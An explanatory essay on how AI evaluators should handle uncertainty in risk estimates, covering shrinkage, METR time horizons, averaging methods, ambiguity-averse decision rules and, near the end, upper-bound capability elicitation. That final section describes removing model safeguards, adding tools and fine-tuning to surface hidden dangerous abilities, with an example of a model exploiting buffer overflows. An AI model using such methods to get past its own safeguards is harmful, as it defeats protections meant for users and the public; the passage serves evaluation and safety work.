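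GiveWell gives an extreme example. Suppose experience suggests that an action's value averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a particular action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The best estimate after shrinkage is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Past a certain point, a bigger claim with proportionally bigger error bars should raise the estimate less. By the same reasoning, a very high score on a test that few people trust is weak evidence that a model is exceptionally capable.

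The result depends on the prior. GiveWell admits that it is hard to say which group of charities should supply the average, and that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site gave its prior less weight. AI evaluators must also choose a prior and decide how much weight to give it. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, use results from earlier evaluations to predict how often a system will succeed on a new benchmark. They deliberately keep the prior weak, counting it as only two test results. After 31 results, the most that their method uses, the prior has about 6% of the weight, whereas BeerAdvocate's would have 24%.

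A prior based on past models also goes out of date when models improve quickly. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

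Harder measurement and faster progress together make a high score on a noisy test harder to dismiss. When capabilities are harder to measure, evaluators have to rely more on the prior, and faster progress makes the prior less reliable. If the evaluators in the example should have started from 60 instead of 50, a reading of 80 on the noisy test implies a 25% chance of exceeding 70 instead of 6%. On the precise test, the same correction raises the chance only from 81% to 91%.

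Shrinkage is sound reasoning, but it favours developers less than it might seem to. Developers mostly cite low scores to support a release. Learning that such a test was noisy moves the estimate back up, unless the evaluators had expected an even lower score.

### What stays fixed when the range widens

Time horizons also show why it matters whether the "best guess" that stays the same is the mean or the median. A model's time horizon can't be less than zero, but it could be many times longer than the estimate. Researchers often describe such a quantity with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its mean is higher than its median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The mean equals the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

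Suppose evaluators estimate a median time horizon of 10 hours, with s equal to 0.5, and then raise s to 1.5. They could keep either the median or the mean unchanged, but not both.

| | Median | Mean | Chance of more than 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 36% |
| s = 1.5, same median | 10 hours | 30.8 hours | 45% |
| s = 1.5, same mean | 3.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 22% |

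If the danger line is at 12 hours, both the median and the mean start below it. Widening a bell curve would always raise the chance of crossing the line in that situation, but here the chance rises if the median stays fixed and falls if the mean stays fixed. Two evaluators could agree that the best guess hasn't moved and that the range has tripled on the log scale, and still disagree about whether the model has become more likely to be dangerous, because one takes the best guess to be the median and the other takes it to be the mean.

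Real estimates are lopsided in this way. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which extends about 7 hours below the estimate and 54 hours above it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* attributes this to the shortage of long tasks in METR's test set, which leaves the upper end less certain than the lower. The set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

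An error can be symmetric in ratio terms and still raise the mean in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour time horizon would become either 5.2 or 27.6 hours. If the two are equally likely, the mean is 16.4 hours, more than four hours above the original estimate.

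Whether harm is convex also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If each doubling of the time horizon adds the same amount of harm, the loss function is a straight line when evaluators measure capability in doublings. When they measure it in hours, each extra hour adds less harm than the one before, so a wider spread around the same mean number of hours lowers expected harm. Given the whole distribution and the harm at each level, expected harm is the same on either scale, but whether "the average stayed the same and the range got wider" is true depends on which scale evaluators use.

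In practice, evaluators can usually tell from their evidence whether the median or the mean should stay fixed as uncertainty grows. METR's headline figure is closer to a median, so finding a new source of error that is equally likely to push it up or down is a reason to widen the range around it. Widening the range raises the mean, and also raises expected harm if harm is proportional to hours. This supports "yes" for time horizons, though much of the increase comes from values that METR's tests can't measure. In the wide distribution with a median of 10 hours, the top 5% of values, all above 118 hours, contribute about 44% of the mean. A test set with no task over 30 hours gives very little evidence about those values.

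A newly found problem may also shift the central estimate. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human completion times, the intervals around the time horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A developer who described both findings as "more uncertainty" would be hiding the rise in the horizons, which was the larger effect.

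### Doubt that a probability already includes

Suppose evaluators can't decide between two accounts of how a model's test scores relate to its real abilities. One gives a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold, and the other gives a 49% chance. If the evaluators find the accounts equally plausible, their probability is the average, 25%. That average already includes their doubt about which account is right, so raising it to 30% because of that doubt would count it twice.

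Evaluators can't expect better testing to raise or lower their estimate of harm on average. If they expected the estimate to rise on average, they would already have a reason to raise it. This principle is often called *conservation of expected evidence*.

Even so, upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely. Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that only the average of the possible new forecasts has to match the current one, so a forecaster can reasonably expect many small moves in one direction and a few large ones in the other. He gives the example of someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election. Since the evidence so far favours the candidate, the next piece probably will too, and might raise the forecast to 63%, while a surprise might lower it to 54%. The average stays at 60% if the rise is twice as likely as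 the fall.

In the running example, the better test narrows the evaluators' wide curve to a standard deviation of 10, and there is a 72% chance that it will lower their probability that the model exceeds 70. So if a developer's risk estimates keep falling as testing improves, that doesn't prove the early ones were too cautious. They may have correctly included the smaller chance that testing would raise the estimated risk.

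The double-counting objection applies only to figures that already include all the relevant uncertainty, and evaluators' figures often don't. METR's original analysis treated the human completion time for each task as exactly known, so adding that uncertainty corrected an omission. Real forecasters also fail to be coherent. If someone's estimates are repeatedly too low, that pattern of errors is a reason to raise the next estimate, but a wide range alone would not justify the increase.

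GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects more broadly to analysts treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent because they produce the same expected value. The criticism is fair if "expected value" means the raw output of a spreadsheet, which still needs the kind of shrinkage described above. The criticism has less force against a probability that someone reached after making that adjustment.

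Shrinkage can itself cause double counting if it is applied twice. Suppose one evaluator gets the noisy reading of 80 and correctly reports a best guess of 56. Her manager mistakes the 56 for a raw test score with an error of 20 and shrinks it again to 51.2. The chance of exceeding 70 then comes out at 1.8%, lower than the 2.3% they would have given with no test, so an alarming result has made the model look safer.

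### The dispute over geometric means

An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk argued that accounting for uncertainty makes the estimated risk much lower. The entrant used a six-step model of how people might permanently lose control to an AI system, and a survey in which 42 people gave a probability for each step. Ignoring uncertainty gave a risk of 18.7%. The entrant then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together. About half of the results were below 3%, and the headline estimate was 1.6%.

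The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each of the 5,000 results from a probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of results, and converts the answer back into a probability. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same results was about 9.6%.

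The arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds can differ a lot even with two estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears from one expert that an event has a 1% probability and from another that it has a 10% probability, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to a probability of 3.2%.

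Critics of the essay objected that decisions need the arithmetic mean. In the case of the evaluators torn between 1% and 49%, suppose a $20 million safeguard would prevent a $100 million loss if the model is over the threshold. The safeguard prevents an average of $1 million of loss on the first account and $49 million on the second. If the two accounts are equally likely, the average is $25 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, so a developer using it would value the safeguard at $9 million and turn it down. If one account gave a probability of exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, even if the other account gave a high probability.

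Another objection was to the random mixing of answers from different respondents. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every simulated world includes at least one of the 10% answers. The mixing makes sense if people's errors on different steps are unrelated, but not if some people are more worried about AI at every step. The entrant replied that the correlations in the survey were modest, and checked the effect by multiplying each real respondent's own six answers, which gave an arithmetic mean of about 17.3%.

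Keeping each person's answers together gives an estimate of 17.3%, close to the one that ignored uncertainty. Mixing answers across people lowers it to 9.6%, and switching to the geometric mean lowers it further to 1.6%. Most of the reduction comes from the choice of mean, and very little from uncertainty itself.

The geometric mean is useful for combining several people's forecasts into one. When well-informed forecasters have each weighed all the evidence, the geometric mean of their odds has scored better than the arithmetic mean in some comparisons. But when someone has a spread of possible risks that reflects her own beliefs, and needs to decide what to do, the arithmetic mean is the right one. The essay's point about the shape of the distribution still holds. It may well be that the risk is probably low but the average is several times higher, and a developer would want to know both.

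### Why poorly understood risks keep high estimates

Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, suggests why uncertainty and high risk estimates so often go together. When people first hear of a plausible threat to human survival, they might reasonably think there is about a 10% chance that it is a major risk. If they could study it properly, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. They can do much of that study for a risk like climate change, which has good models and a long record of evidence. They mostly can't for misaligned AI, so their estimate stays near 10%.

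Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and has a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. The player can't see the payouts, but the first machine has a model number, so a call to the manufacturer will probably settle which kind it is. The second has no markings. The player will most likely soon be almost sure that the first machine never pays, but will still give the second a 10% chance. At that point it is rational to prefer the second machine, even though it was never any better than the first.

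Uncertainty doesn't raise any estimate in this story. If ten machines had model numbers, on average nine estimates would drop to zero and one would rise to 100%, leaving the average at 10%. The unmarked machine looks good only in comparison with the machines that research has ruled out. So when the least understood risks are at the top of a list, it doesn't follow that poor understanding put them there by raising their estimates.

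A reader commenting on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* challenged the 10% starting probability. The reader thought that for about 99% of the ideas that provoke an initial "maybe", further study would lower the probability to 1% or less, so the starting probability should be at most about 2%, even if the remaining 1% of ideas were certain disasters. Garfinkel answered that the 10% was only for the most plausible candidates, and that most suggestions, such as a collapse in honeybee numbers, should start below 1%. He also accepts that the prior matters a great deal when evidence is scarce, and that some people seem to start near 50% on AI while others, including him, start low.

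The philosophers Toby Ord and David Thorstad disagree in a similar way about natural pandemics. The fossil record suggests that natural causes of all kinds have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity. But modern travel and crowding may have raised the risk from pandemics, while modern medicine may have lowered it. Ord finds it hard to say which effect is larger. In a passage that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Ord calls this uncertainty "ultimately bad news" because it weakens a powerful argument that the risk was tiny.

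Ord's remark makes sense if the uncertainty is about ratios. If modern life is equally likely to have multiplied the risk by ten or divided it by ten, the average risk is about five times what it was, because a tiny probability can rise by much more than it can fall. Thorstad complains that Ord gives almost no positive argument for his final figure, a one in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from natural pandemics by 2100, when the true probability could be many orders of magnitude lower. Multiplying the risk by five matters if it started at one in 10,000, but a risk that started at one in ten billion would still be only one in two billion.

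## The case for leaving the estimate alone and deciding more cautiously

A developer can agree that an average probability already accounts for uncertainty about which probability is right, and still treat a poorly supported 4% more cautiously than a well-established one. On this view, that uncertainty is a good reason to choose more cautious actions, but not to raise the risk estimate above what the evidence supports.

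If two gambles carry the same average probability of the same harm, anyone who goes by expected harm must treat them alike, even if one probability is more uncertain. People who want to treat them differently need another decision rule. Economists have been proposing such rules for more than sixty years, and arguing about whether a rational person could follow them.

### Ellsberg's urn

The argument goes back to imaginary bets in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Before drawing one ball, a player chooses between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. The player then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow. Both times they choose the bet with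 known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below one third, but preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that it is above one third, because yellow adds the same amount to both bets. The pattern violates the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that an outcome on which two bets pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg tried the bets on leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Several, including Savage, still made choices that violated the principle.

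The urn is a problem for anyone who wants to express caution by adjusting an estimate. Suppose a player starts with one third for each colour and lowers black to one quarter. That explains why the player prefers red to black. But yellow must then rise to five twelfths, so red or yellow would win three quarters of the time, against two thirds for black or yellow, and the player ought to prefer red or yellow. Raising black instead explains the preference for black or yellow, but not the preference for red over black. The adjustment has to change direction with the bet, so it can't be a belief about the urn. Ellsberg concluded that people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than they think, "without actually expecting the worst".

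None of this shows that people should avoid ambiguity. Ellsberg thought the minority who preferred the unknown odds were just as reasonable. In some experiments with losses instead of winnings, most people have preferred the unknown odds, which makes the urn example harder to apply to AI risk, where the stakes are losses.

### Three rules and one example

Suppose releasing a model has either a 1% or a 7% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and the evaluators find the two estimates equally credible. A safeguard would remove the harm but costs the equivalent of 45 units of harm. Without the safeguard, expected harm is 10 units if the chance is 1% and 70 if it is 7%, for an average of 40. A developer that goes by expected value would decline the safeguard, just as it would if it knew the chance was 4%.

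Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single probability distribution with a set of them, Π. The decision-maker rates each option f by its expected utility on the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the option with the highest rating:

V(f) = min E_π[u(f)], taken over all π in Π

Here u is utility, the value of an outcome to the decision-maker. When the outcomes are harms, the rule takes each option's highest expected harm across the accounts and chooses the option where that figure is lowest. The figure is 70 for releasing without the safeguard and 45 for the safeguard, so a developer who follows maxmin buys the safeguard. The "worst case" is the account that puts the chance of disaster at 7%, not the disaster itself. Someone who compared worst outcomes would weigh 1,000 against 45 and would pay almost anything for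 the safeguard.

Maxmin also explains the choices people make with the urn. Under the least favourable mix for each bet, a bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, while a bet on black or yellow is worth $67 and a bet on red or yellow is worth $33.

A weighted version called *alpha-maxmin*, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the most favourable distribution some say as well:

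V(f) = α × min E_π[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max E_π[u(f)]

The weight α measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is. Releasing without the safeguard counts as a loss of 70α + 10(1 − α), which exceeds 45 once α is above about 0.58. Ellsberg's rule weighted the best single estimate by the decision-maker's confidence in it and gave the remaining weight to the worst case. If the best estimate is a loss of 40, a developer following this rule buys the safeguard unless its confidence is above 83%.

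Neither maxmin nor alpha-maxmin takes account of how credible each distribution is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The decision-maker calculates the expected utility under each distribution, applies a function φ to each result, and averages the outputs, weighted by μ, the credibility of each distribution. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as expected value. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, a good distribution doesn't fully make up for an equally credible bad one. In the example, suppose φ is minus the square of expected harm. The squares of 10 and 70 are 100 and 4,900, which average 2,500, the square of 50. A developer using this rule treats the gamble as being as bad as a sure loss of 50, and so buys the safeguard.

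Unlike a convex loss function, which changes expected harm itself, φ squares expected harms that the evaluators have already calculated. Their estimate is still 40, and if they knew the probability was 4%, the developer would treat the gamble as a loss of 40 and decline.

Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate the attitude with a manager who consults several experts and guesses that a particular one has a 20% chance of being the best informed. The manager has much less evidence for that figure than for a 20% chance in a lottery with published odds, and would like to be more careful with it. They also object that maxmin doesn't separate belief from taste. If one developer considers probabilities from 1% to 7% and another considers 0% to 10%, the second may know less or may be more cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which. The smooth model separates the two by representing belief with μ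 and caution with φ, and it includes maxmin as an extreme case. With cubes in place of squares, the developer treats the gamble as a sure loss of about 56. With tenth powers the figure is about 65, and it approaches the maxmin value of 70 as the power rises.

The table shows the certain loss that a developer using each rule would consider as bad as releasing without the safeguard. The last column assumes the evaluators give the 7% account only a one-in-ten chance of being right.

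| Rule | Accounts equally credible | 7% account has one chance in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 40, declines | 16, declines |
| Maxmin | 70, buys | 70, buys |
| Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 | 55, buys | 55, buys |
| Smooth, with squares | 50, buys | 24, declines |

Under maxmin, evidence against the alarming account makes no difference until it is strong enough to remove that account from the set. That seems hard to defend when the evaluators have a view about how credible each account is, but it is easier to defend when they don't, because they would then have to invent the weights they put into the smooth model.

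### What "more ambiguous" means

A developer that wants to be more cautious when ambiguity is greater needs a way to tell when it is greater. Jewitt and Mukerji (2011), in *Ordering Ambiguous Acts*, give two definitions. On the first, option A is more ambiguous than option B if people who don't mind ambiguity are indifferent between them and everyone averse to ambiguity prefers B. In the alpha-maxmin model, a bet on an event becomes more ambiguous in this sense when the interval of possible probabilities widens around the same centre. In the smooth ambiguity model, the probabilities must undergo something like a mean-preserving spread.

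If the two accounts in the example move apart to 0% and 8%, expected harm stays at 40. The loss the developer treats as equivalent rises from 70 to 80 under maxmin, from 55 to 60 under alpha-maxmin with α at 0.75, and from 50 to about 57 with squares.

This is the same idea as Rothschild and Stiglitz's, applied to the probability of harm instead of the capability score, and the two are easy to confuse. In the running example, replacing the narrow curve with the wide one raises the estimated chance of exceeding 70 from 2.3% to 15.9%. There is ambiguity when the evaluators can't tell which curve is right. If they find both equally credible, their estimate is 9.1%, but a maxmin developer acts as if it were 15.9%.

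The other definition also covers options with different averages. Under it, one option is more ambiguous than another if people who are more averse to ambiguity demand more compensation for switching to it. Jewitt and Mukerji compare an urn of 100 balls, 30 to 70 of them red, with an urn in which 60 to 80 are red. Someone with α at one half values a bet that pays $100 on red at $50 for the first urn and $70 for the second, and so needs $20 to switch to the first. A maxmin decider, who is more averse to ambiguity, values the bets at $30 and $60, and so needs $30. The first urn is therefore more ambiguous, although nobody is indifferent between the two.

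### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual urn choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or turning down free information.

For example, suppose a player must choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", and can first ask whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the player chooses between red and black. Before asking, a maxmin player prefers "black or yellow", which wins two times in three whatever the mix. If the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in the set, the chance of red is between one third and certainty, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. The player now bets on red, contrary to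 the earlier plan. A player who foresees this would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing the answer.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this player doesn't dislike information, but would have to choose after hearing the answer, when their preferences will have changed. If the player could commit in advance to a bet for each possible answer, the information could never do harm, because one available plan would be to ignore it. The title refers to a known trade-off. A theory can't simultaneously allow every attitude to ambiguity, make each choice depend only on what may still happen, and guarantee that people carry out their original plans. Savage's theory achieves the last two by ruling out the urn choices. In Siniscalchi's view, calling the alternatives irrational only expresses a preference about which property to give up.

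The reply shows that the behaviour is coherent, but not that a developer should want to behave that way. A company that avoided a free safety test because it distrusted its own reaction to the result would struggle to justify this to a regulator. But a developer can commit itself more easily than a gambler can, by writing down before a test what it will do after each result and having someone else hold it to the plan.

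Al-Najjar and Weinstein also doubt that the sets of probabilities in these theories should be called "beliefs", because the theories don't usefully explain how people should revise them. They attribute the urn choices to a sensible habit that people misapply. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so it is wise to be suspicious, and people remain suspicious in experiments where nobody has rigged anything. If that is right, a regulator reading a developer's results has more reason for suspicion than a player at the urn, because the developer usually chose the tests. That suspicion would be a reason to revise the estimate rather than to adopt a new decision rule.

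### Which probabilities belong in the set

Another objection is that the answer depends on which accounts someone chooses to include. If a critic persuades the developer to add a third account, on which the probability of harm is 20%, a maxmin developer will pay up to 200 for the safeguard instead of 70, even if almost nobody believes the new account. In the smooth model with squares, giving this account a credibility of 1% raises the limit only from 50 to about 54.

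Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if a person's preferences satisfy their axioms, those preferences determine a unique set of probability distributions. This answers the objection that the set is meaningless, but it is little help to a developer that hasn't yet decided what to prefer and wants to know which accounts of the system its test results support.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* suggests a more practical use for the set. If a choice is better on every distribution in the set, a decision-maker can defend it to anyone who accepts the set. In the example, a safeguard costing 8 is worth buying on both accounts, and one costing 80 is worth buying on neither. A safeguard costing 45 is worth buying on one account but not the other, so the decision-maker needs another way to choose, and the paper's axioms lead to maxmin for such cases. Maxmin then decides only the cases that the evidence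 doesn't settle, although a set that includes far-fetched accounts will produce a great many of them.

The smooth model also requires arbitrary choices, in this case of the credibility weights and the shape of φ. A developer that raises expected harms to any power above about 1.43 will buy the safeguard for 45, and a slightly less cautious one won't. Evidence about the AI system can't show which power is right. Defenders could fairly answer that this is true of any attitude to risk, and that stating an arbitrary number openly is better than hiding it in a probability.

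### Ambiguity on the side of caution

These rules favour the option with the better-known odds, which may not be the safer one. The example so far has assumed that the safeguard costs exactly 45, but the cost of delaying or restricting a model is often as unclear as the harm, because it includes benefits that people never receive. Suppose the safeguard costs either 5 or 85, with equal credibility, which keeps the average at 45. A maxmin developer now compares 85 with 70 and releases without the safeguard. The developer that squares expected harms does the same, because it counts the safeguard as a loss of about 60 and the unprotected release as a loss of 50. An alpha-maxmin developer declines the safeguard at any α above 0.25, which includes every such developer that chose the safeguard when its cost was certain.

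Studies of insurance point to similar limits. In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) use the smooth model to show that ambiguity aversion always increases what people will pay to eliminate a risk, but can reduce what they will pay to make a loss less likely. People pay for prevention whether or not the loss occurs, and the payment hurts most if the loss occurs anyway, because they are then poorer. Ambiguity-averse people give that possibility more weight. The result for prevention isn't general, however. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both kinds of spending when people must make the effort before the uncertainty resolves.

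Even without any such effect, a measure that leaves the ambiguity in place is worth no more to the developer that squares expected harms than to one that goes by expected value. If a safeguard takes one percentage point off both probabilities, so that they become 0% and 6%, both developers will pay 10 for it.

Protection may also fail. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that when customers don't know how likely their insurer is to pay out, those who dislike ambiguity more want less insurance. A developer unsure whether its misuse filters work is in a similar position. Aversion to ambiguity could lead it to spend less on the filters, and perhaps more on something it understands better, such as limiting who can use the model.

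The *precautionary principle* in environmental law resembles maxmin but is looser. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions call for restrictions whenever serious harm is possible, and some also require those behind an activity to prove that it is safe.

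The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Restricting a technology also creates risks, so a principle that forbids every serious possible harm forbids both the technology and the restriction. In his view, people get guidance from the principle only by overlooking the risks on one side. The safeguard that costs either 5 or 85 is a small example of this problem.

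The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, which applies only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, face a realistic outcome they could not accept, and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Under those conditions the principle doesn't forbid everything, because the cautious option has no unacceptable outcome. Sunstein also accepts a limited principle for catastrophes. Gardiner's principle is more convincing than the broader one, but it may not cover many decisions about AI, because people who expect advanced models to cure diseases won't agree that they care little about the gains.

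### Who sees the adjustment

Alary and colleagues observe that an ambiguity-averse person acts like an expected-value decider with more pessimistic beliefs. How pessimistic those beliefs are depends on the decision. The developer that squares expected harms will pay up to 50 to remove the harm, as if its probability were 5%. For a smaller measure, which reduces the damage from 1,000 units to 990, it will pay about 0.62, as if the probability were 6.2%. For the safeguard that lowers both probabilities by one percentage point, it acts on the unadjusted 4%. If the ambiguity is about benefits, pessimism lowers the probability instead of raising it. Evaluators who report a more pessimistic estimate therefore have to guess which decision it will inform, and the same estimate may inform several.

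Raising the estimate also invites double counting. If the evaluators add a percentage point to each account and report 2% and 8%, a manager who takes these as honest estimates and applies the squares will treat the release as a loss of about 58. The company will then buy a safeguard costing 55 that the manager would have rejected on the original figures.

Keeping caution out of the estimate also makes it clear who is responsible for the caution. How much to spend on protection when the account of a system's capabilities is doubtful is a question about values, on which evaluators have no special authority. If the caution is in the decision rule, a board or a regulator can see that the developer put the probability at 4% and chose to spend more than the expected harm justified, and can object to either the estimate or the spending. If it is in the estimate, outsiders see only a higher probability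 and may conclude that a test found something, or years later that the evaluators were poor forecasters. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, it avoided some of this confusion by giving uncertainty as the reason.

The approach requires evaluators to report more than an average. A manager who hears only "4%" can't tell a well-established probability from an even split between 1% and 7%, and so can't apply any of these rules.

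## The case that capability tests err on the low side

Many people who test AI systems think that estimates of their capabilities are usually too low. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because it may have refused, lacked a tool, run out of time or needed one more attempt. If most testing errors hide ability, evaluators who learn that their tests were weak should raise their best guess as well as widen the range around it.

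Suppose the narrow curve in the running example, with a best guess of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, is based on the test results without any correction. The evaluators then find a fault in the testing. A symmetric fault is equally likely to have made the score 10 points too high or too low. A one-sided fault is equally likely to have had no effect or to have made the score 20 points too low. Harm grows by a factor of e with every 10 points.

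| Fault in the testing | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 70 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 2.3% | 245 |
| Symmetric | 50 | 14.1 | 8.0% | 378 |
| One-sided | 60 | 14.1 | 26.1% | 1,026 |

Both faults widen the curve by the same amount, but the one-sided fault makes the model more than three times as likely to be over the danger line. It would raise expected harm even if harm rose linearly with capability, because it shifts the whole range upward. The argument therefore assumes only that more capable models do more harm, and doesn't need a convex loss function. It is arguably the strongest argument for "yes", although it concerns a biased estimate rather than uncertainty itself.

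### What a failed test can show

A model's failure on a test should reassure evaluators more when the test was likely to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose that before testing, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. If their testing would reveal the ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers the chance to 4%. If it would reveal the ability only two times in ten, a failure lowers the chance to 26%.

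An evaluator who reported 4% and then learned that the testing was weak should therefore raise the estimate about sixfold. But the correction can't raise it above 30%, because failing a weak test is not evidence of ability. As with any noisy test, the size of the correction depends on the prior.

A model can also fail a task repeatedly in testing and still be able to do it occasionally. If it fails 30 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 10%. A model with a 2% success rate would fail all 30 attempts more often than not, yet a user who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough for an attacker who can see when an attempt has worked.

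### Upper-bound elicitation

To rule out a capability, evaluators need to estimate the most a determined user could get from a model. They try to do this through upper-bound elicitation, which builds up the estimate in stages.

Evaluators begin by removing refusals, usually by testing a version of the model without its safeguards, so that they don't mistake unwillingness for inability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared two families of open models with and without safeguards and found that the difference in estimated dangerous ability grew with model size. It calculated this ability by multiplying how often a model answered dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones. This method overstates the danger if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions. Even a model that no longer refuses may fail a test because it lacks tools.

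Evaluators then supply the tools, computing budget and number of attempts that a serious user would have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff routinely do much of this. They use a small set of practice tasks to choose the tools and controlling software, run the model six times on each task in a larger set, and check that it had enough budget to finish.

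Extra attempts help only where success depends partly on luck. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help most with the mixed third. They might also help with some of the consistent failures, since six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

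Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. If a little training produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. After a lot of training, evaluators can't easily tell whether they uncovered the ability or taught it, but the difference matters less for risk if attackers could do the same training. If training produces no improvement, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failed prompt, although the examples may have been poor. There may also be no examples to use, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that nobody can train a model on types of software flaw that humans haven't discovered.

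Evaluators can interpret a model's score by comparing it with people's results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The comparison shows whether the model can match a skilled contractor, but not how it compares with a state laboratory or how much it would help someone who already has those skills.

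Users will also find better ways to use the model after its release, so evaluators add an allowance for later improvement. They can base it on how much older models' scores rose without any change to the models themselves. This is an extrapolation, and one new technique could raise scores by more than the allowance.

Finally, the evaluators state a level that the model is unlikely to exceed. Suppose ordinary testing puts a model at 38 on the scale of the running example. Removing refusals raises the score to 41, tools and extra attempts to 47, and fine-tuning to 50. The evaluators allow 8 points for later improvement, so their best guess is 58. If the standard deviation is 5 for the measurement error and 6 for the allowance, they can be 95% confident that the model's true ability is below about 71.

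The danger line is 70, so the evaluators can't quite rule out the capability at that level of confidence. If they were surer of the allowance, with a standard deviation of 4, the bound would fall to 68.5 and they could. The test results are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the allowance, the number for which the evaluators have the least evidence.

### Whether tests set only lower bounds

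Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this procedure can't do what it is meant to do. A model that passes a test can do at least what the test required. But evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and one that fails may succeed after further training, or with better tools or new ways of interacting with it. A model may also pick up a missing skill from material that a user gives it during a task, so weak results on every part of a dangerous task don't show that it would fail at the whole task. They conclude that more thorough testing of the current kind can't solve the problem.

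Their main example is a test of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of them, but this was far from an upper bound on its ability. About two months later, a Google team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

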